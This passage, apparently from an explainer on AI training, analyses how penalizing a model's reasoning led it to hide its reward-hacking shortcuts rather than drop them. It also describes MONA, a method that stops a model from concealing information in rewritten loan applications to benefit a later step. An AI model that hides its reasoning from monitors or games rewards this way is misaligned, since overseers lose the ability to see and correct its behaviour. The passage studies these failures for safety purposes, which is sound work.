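If those features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The Price equation accounts for this. An attempt with a mentioned shortcut earns the reward minus the penalty, while one with an unmentioned shortcut earns the whole reward, so unmentioned shortcuts have the higher selection weight.

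Penalizing the model's reasoning was much like the lender deleting the column for group from its application form. The penalty removed the place where a reader could see X being used, but it didn't change the reward for using X. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Paying for each step separately

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the training method described earlier, changes the reward itself. It credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the optimization is "myopic", meaning that it does not extend beyond the present step. The agent can still act with foresight, but only foresight that the overseer has supplied through the approval.

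The lending example shows why MONA kept the model in the loan experiment from hiding nationality in the applications it rewrote. Suppose hiding X makes the text slightly worse, which lowers the reward by 0.01 per applicant, but raises the later lending decision's earnings from 0.10 to 0.35. Ordinary training gives the rewriting step a reward of 0.34 if it hides X and 0.10 if it doesn't, so hiding becomes more common. MONA doesn't count the later profit. An overseer who sees no merit in the odd wording approves of both texts equally, so hiding X scores 0.01 less than not hiding it.

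The lender then earns 0.10 per applicant instead of 0.34. This loss of 0.24 is nearly the whole value of the information, and a designer who wants to keep X out of the decision has to accept it.

The method removes the incentive to pass X on, but training still rewards the deciding step for using X, because that step's immediate reward depends on how the loan performs. If the rewritten text mentions a foreign employer, training will teach the model to use that as a proxy for nationality, just as the lender used district. MONA therefore needs either a rewriting step that removes such traces or an immediate reward that doesn't depend on X.

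MONA also doesn't stop a model from adopting its grader's approval as a goal. A model that predicts the overseer's approval well still gets more reward under MONA than one that predicts it badly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the designer accepts cheating within a single step, which is easier to address, to prevent cheating that takes several. Like consequence invariance, MONA restricts what training rewards and doesn't directly constrain the trained model's goals. A designer could test whether the finished model pursues approval by training one copy to believe the overseer approves of plain rewriting and another to believe the overseer approves of hidden hints, then comparing how they rewrite the same application.
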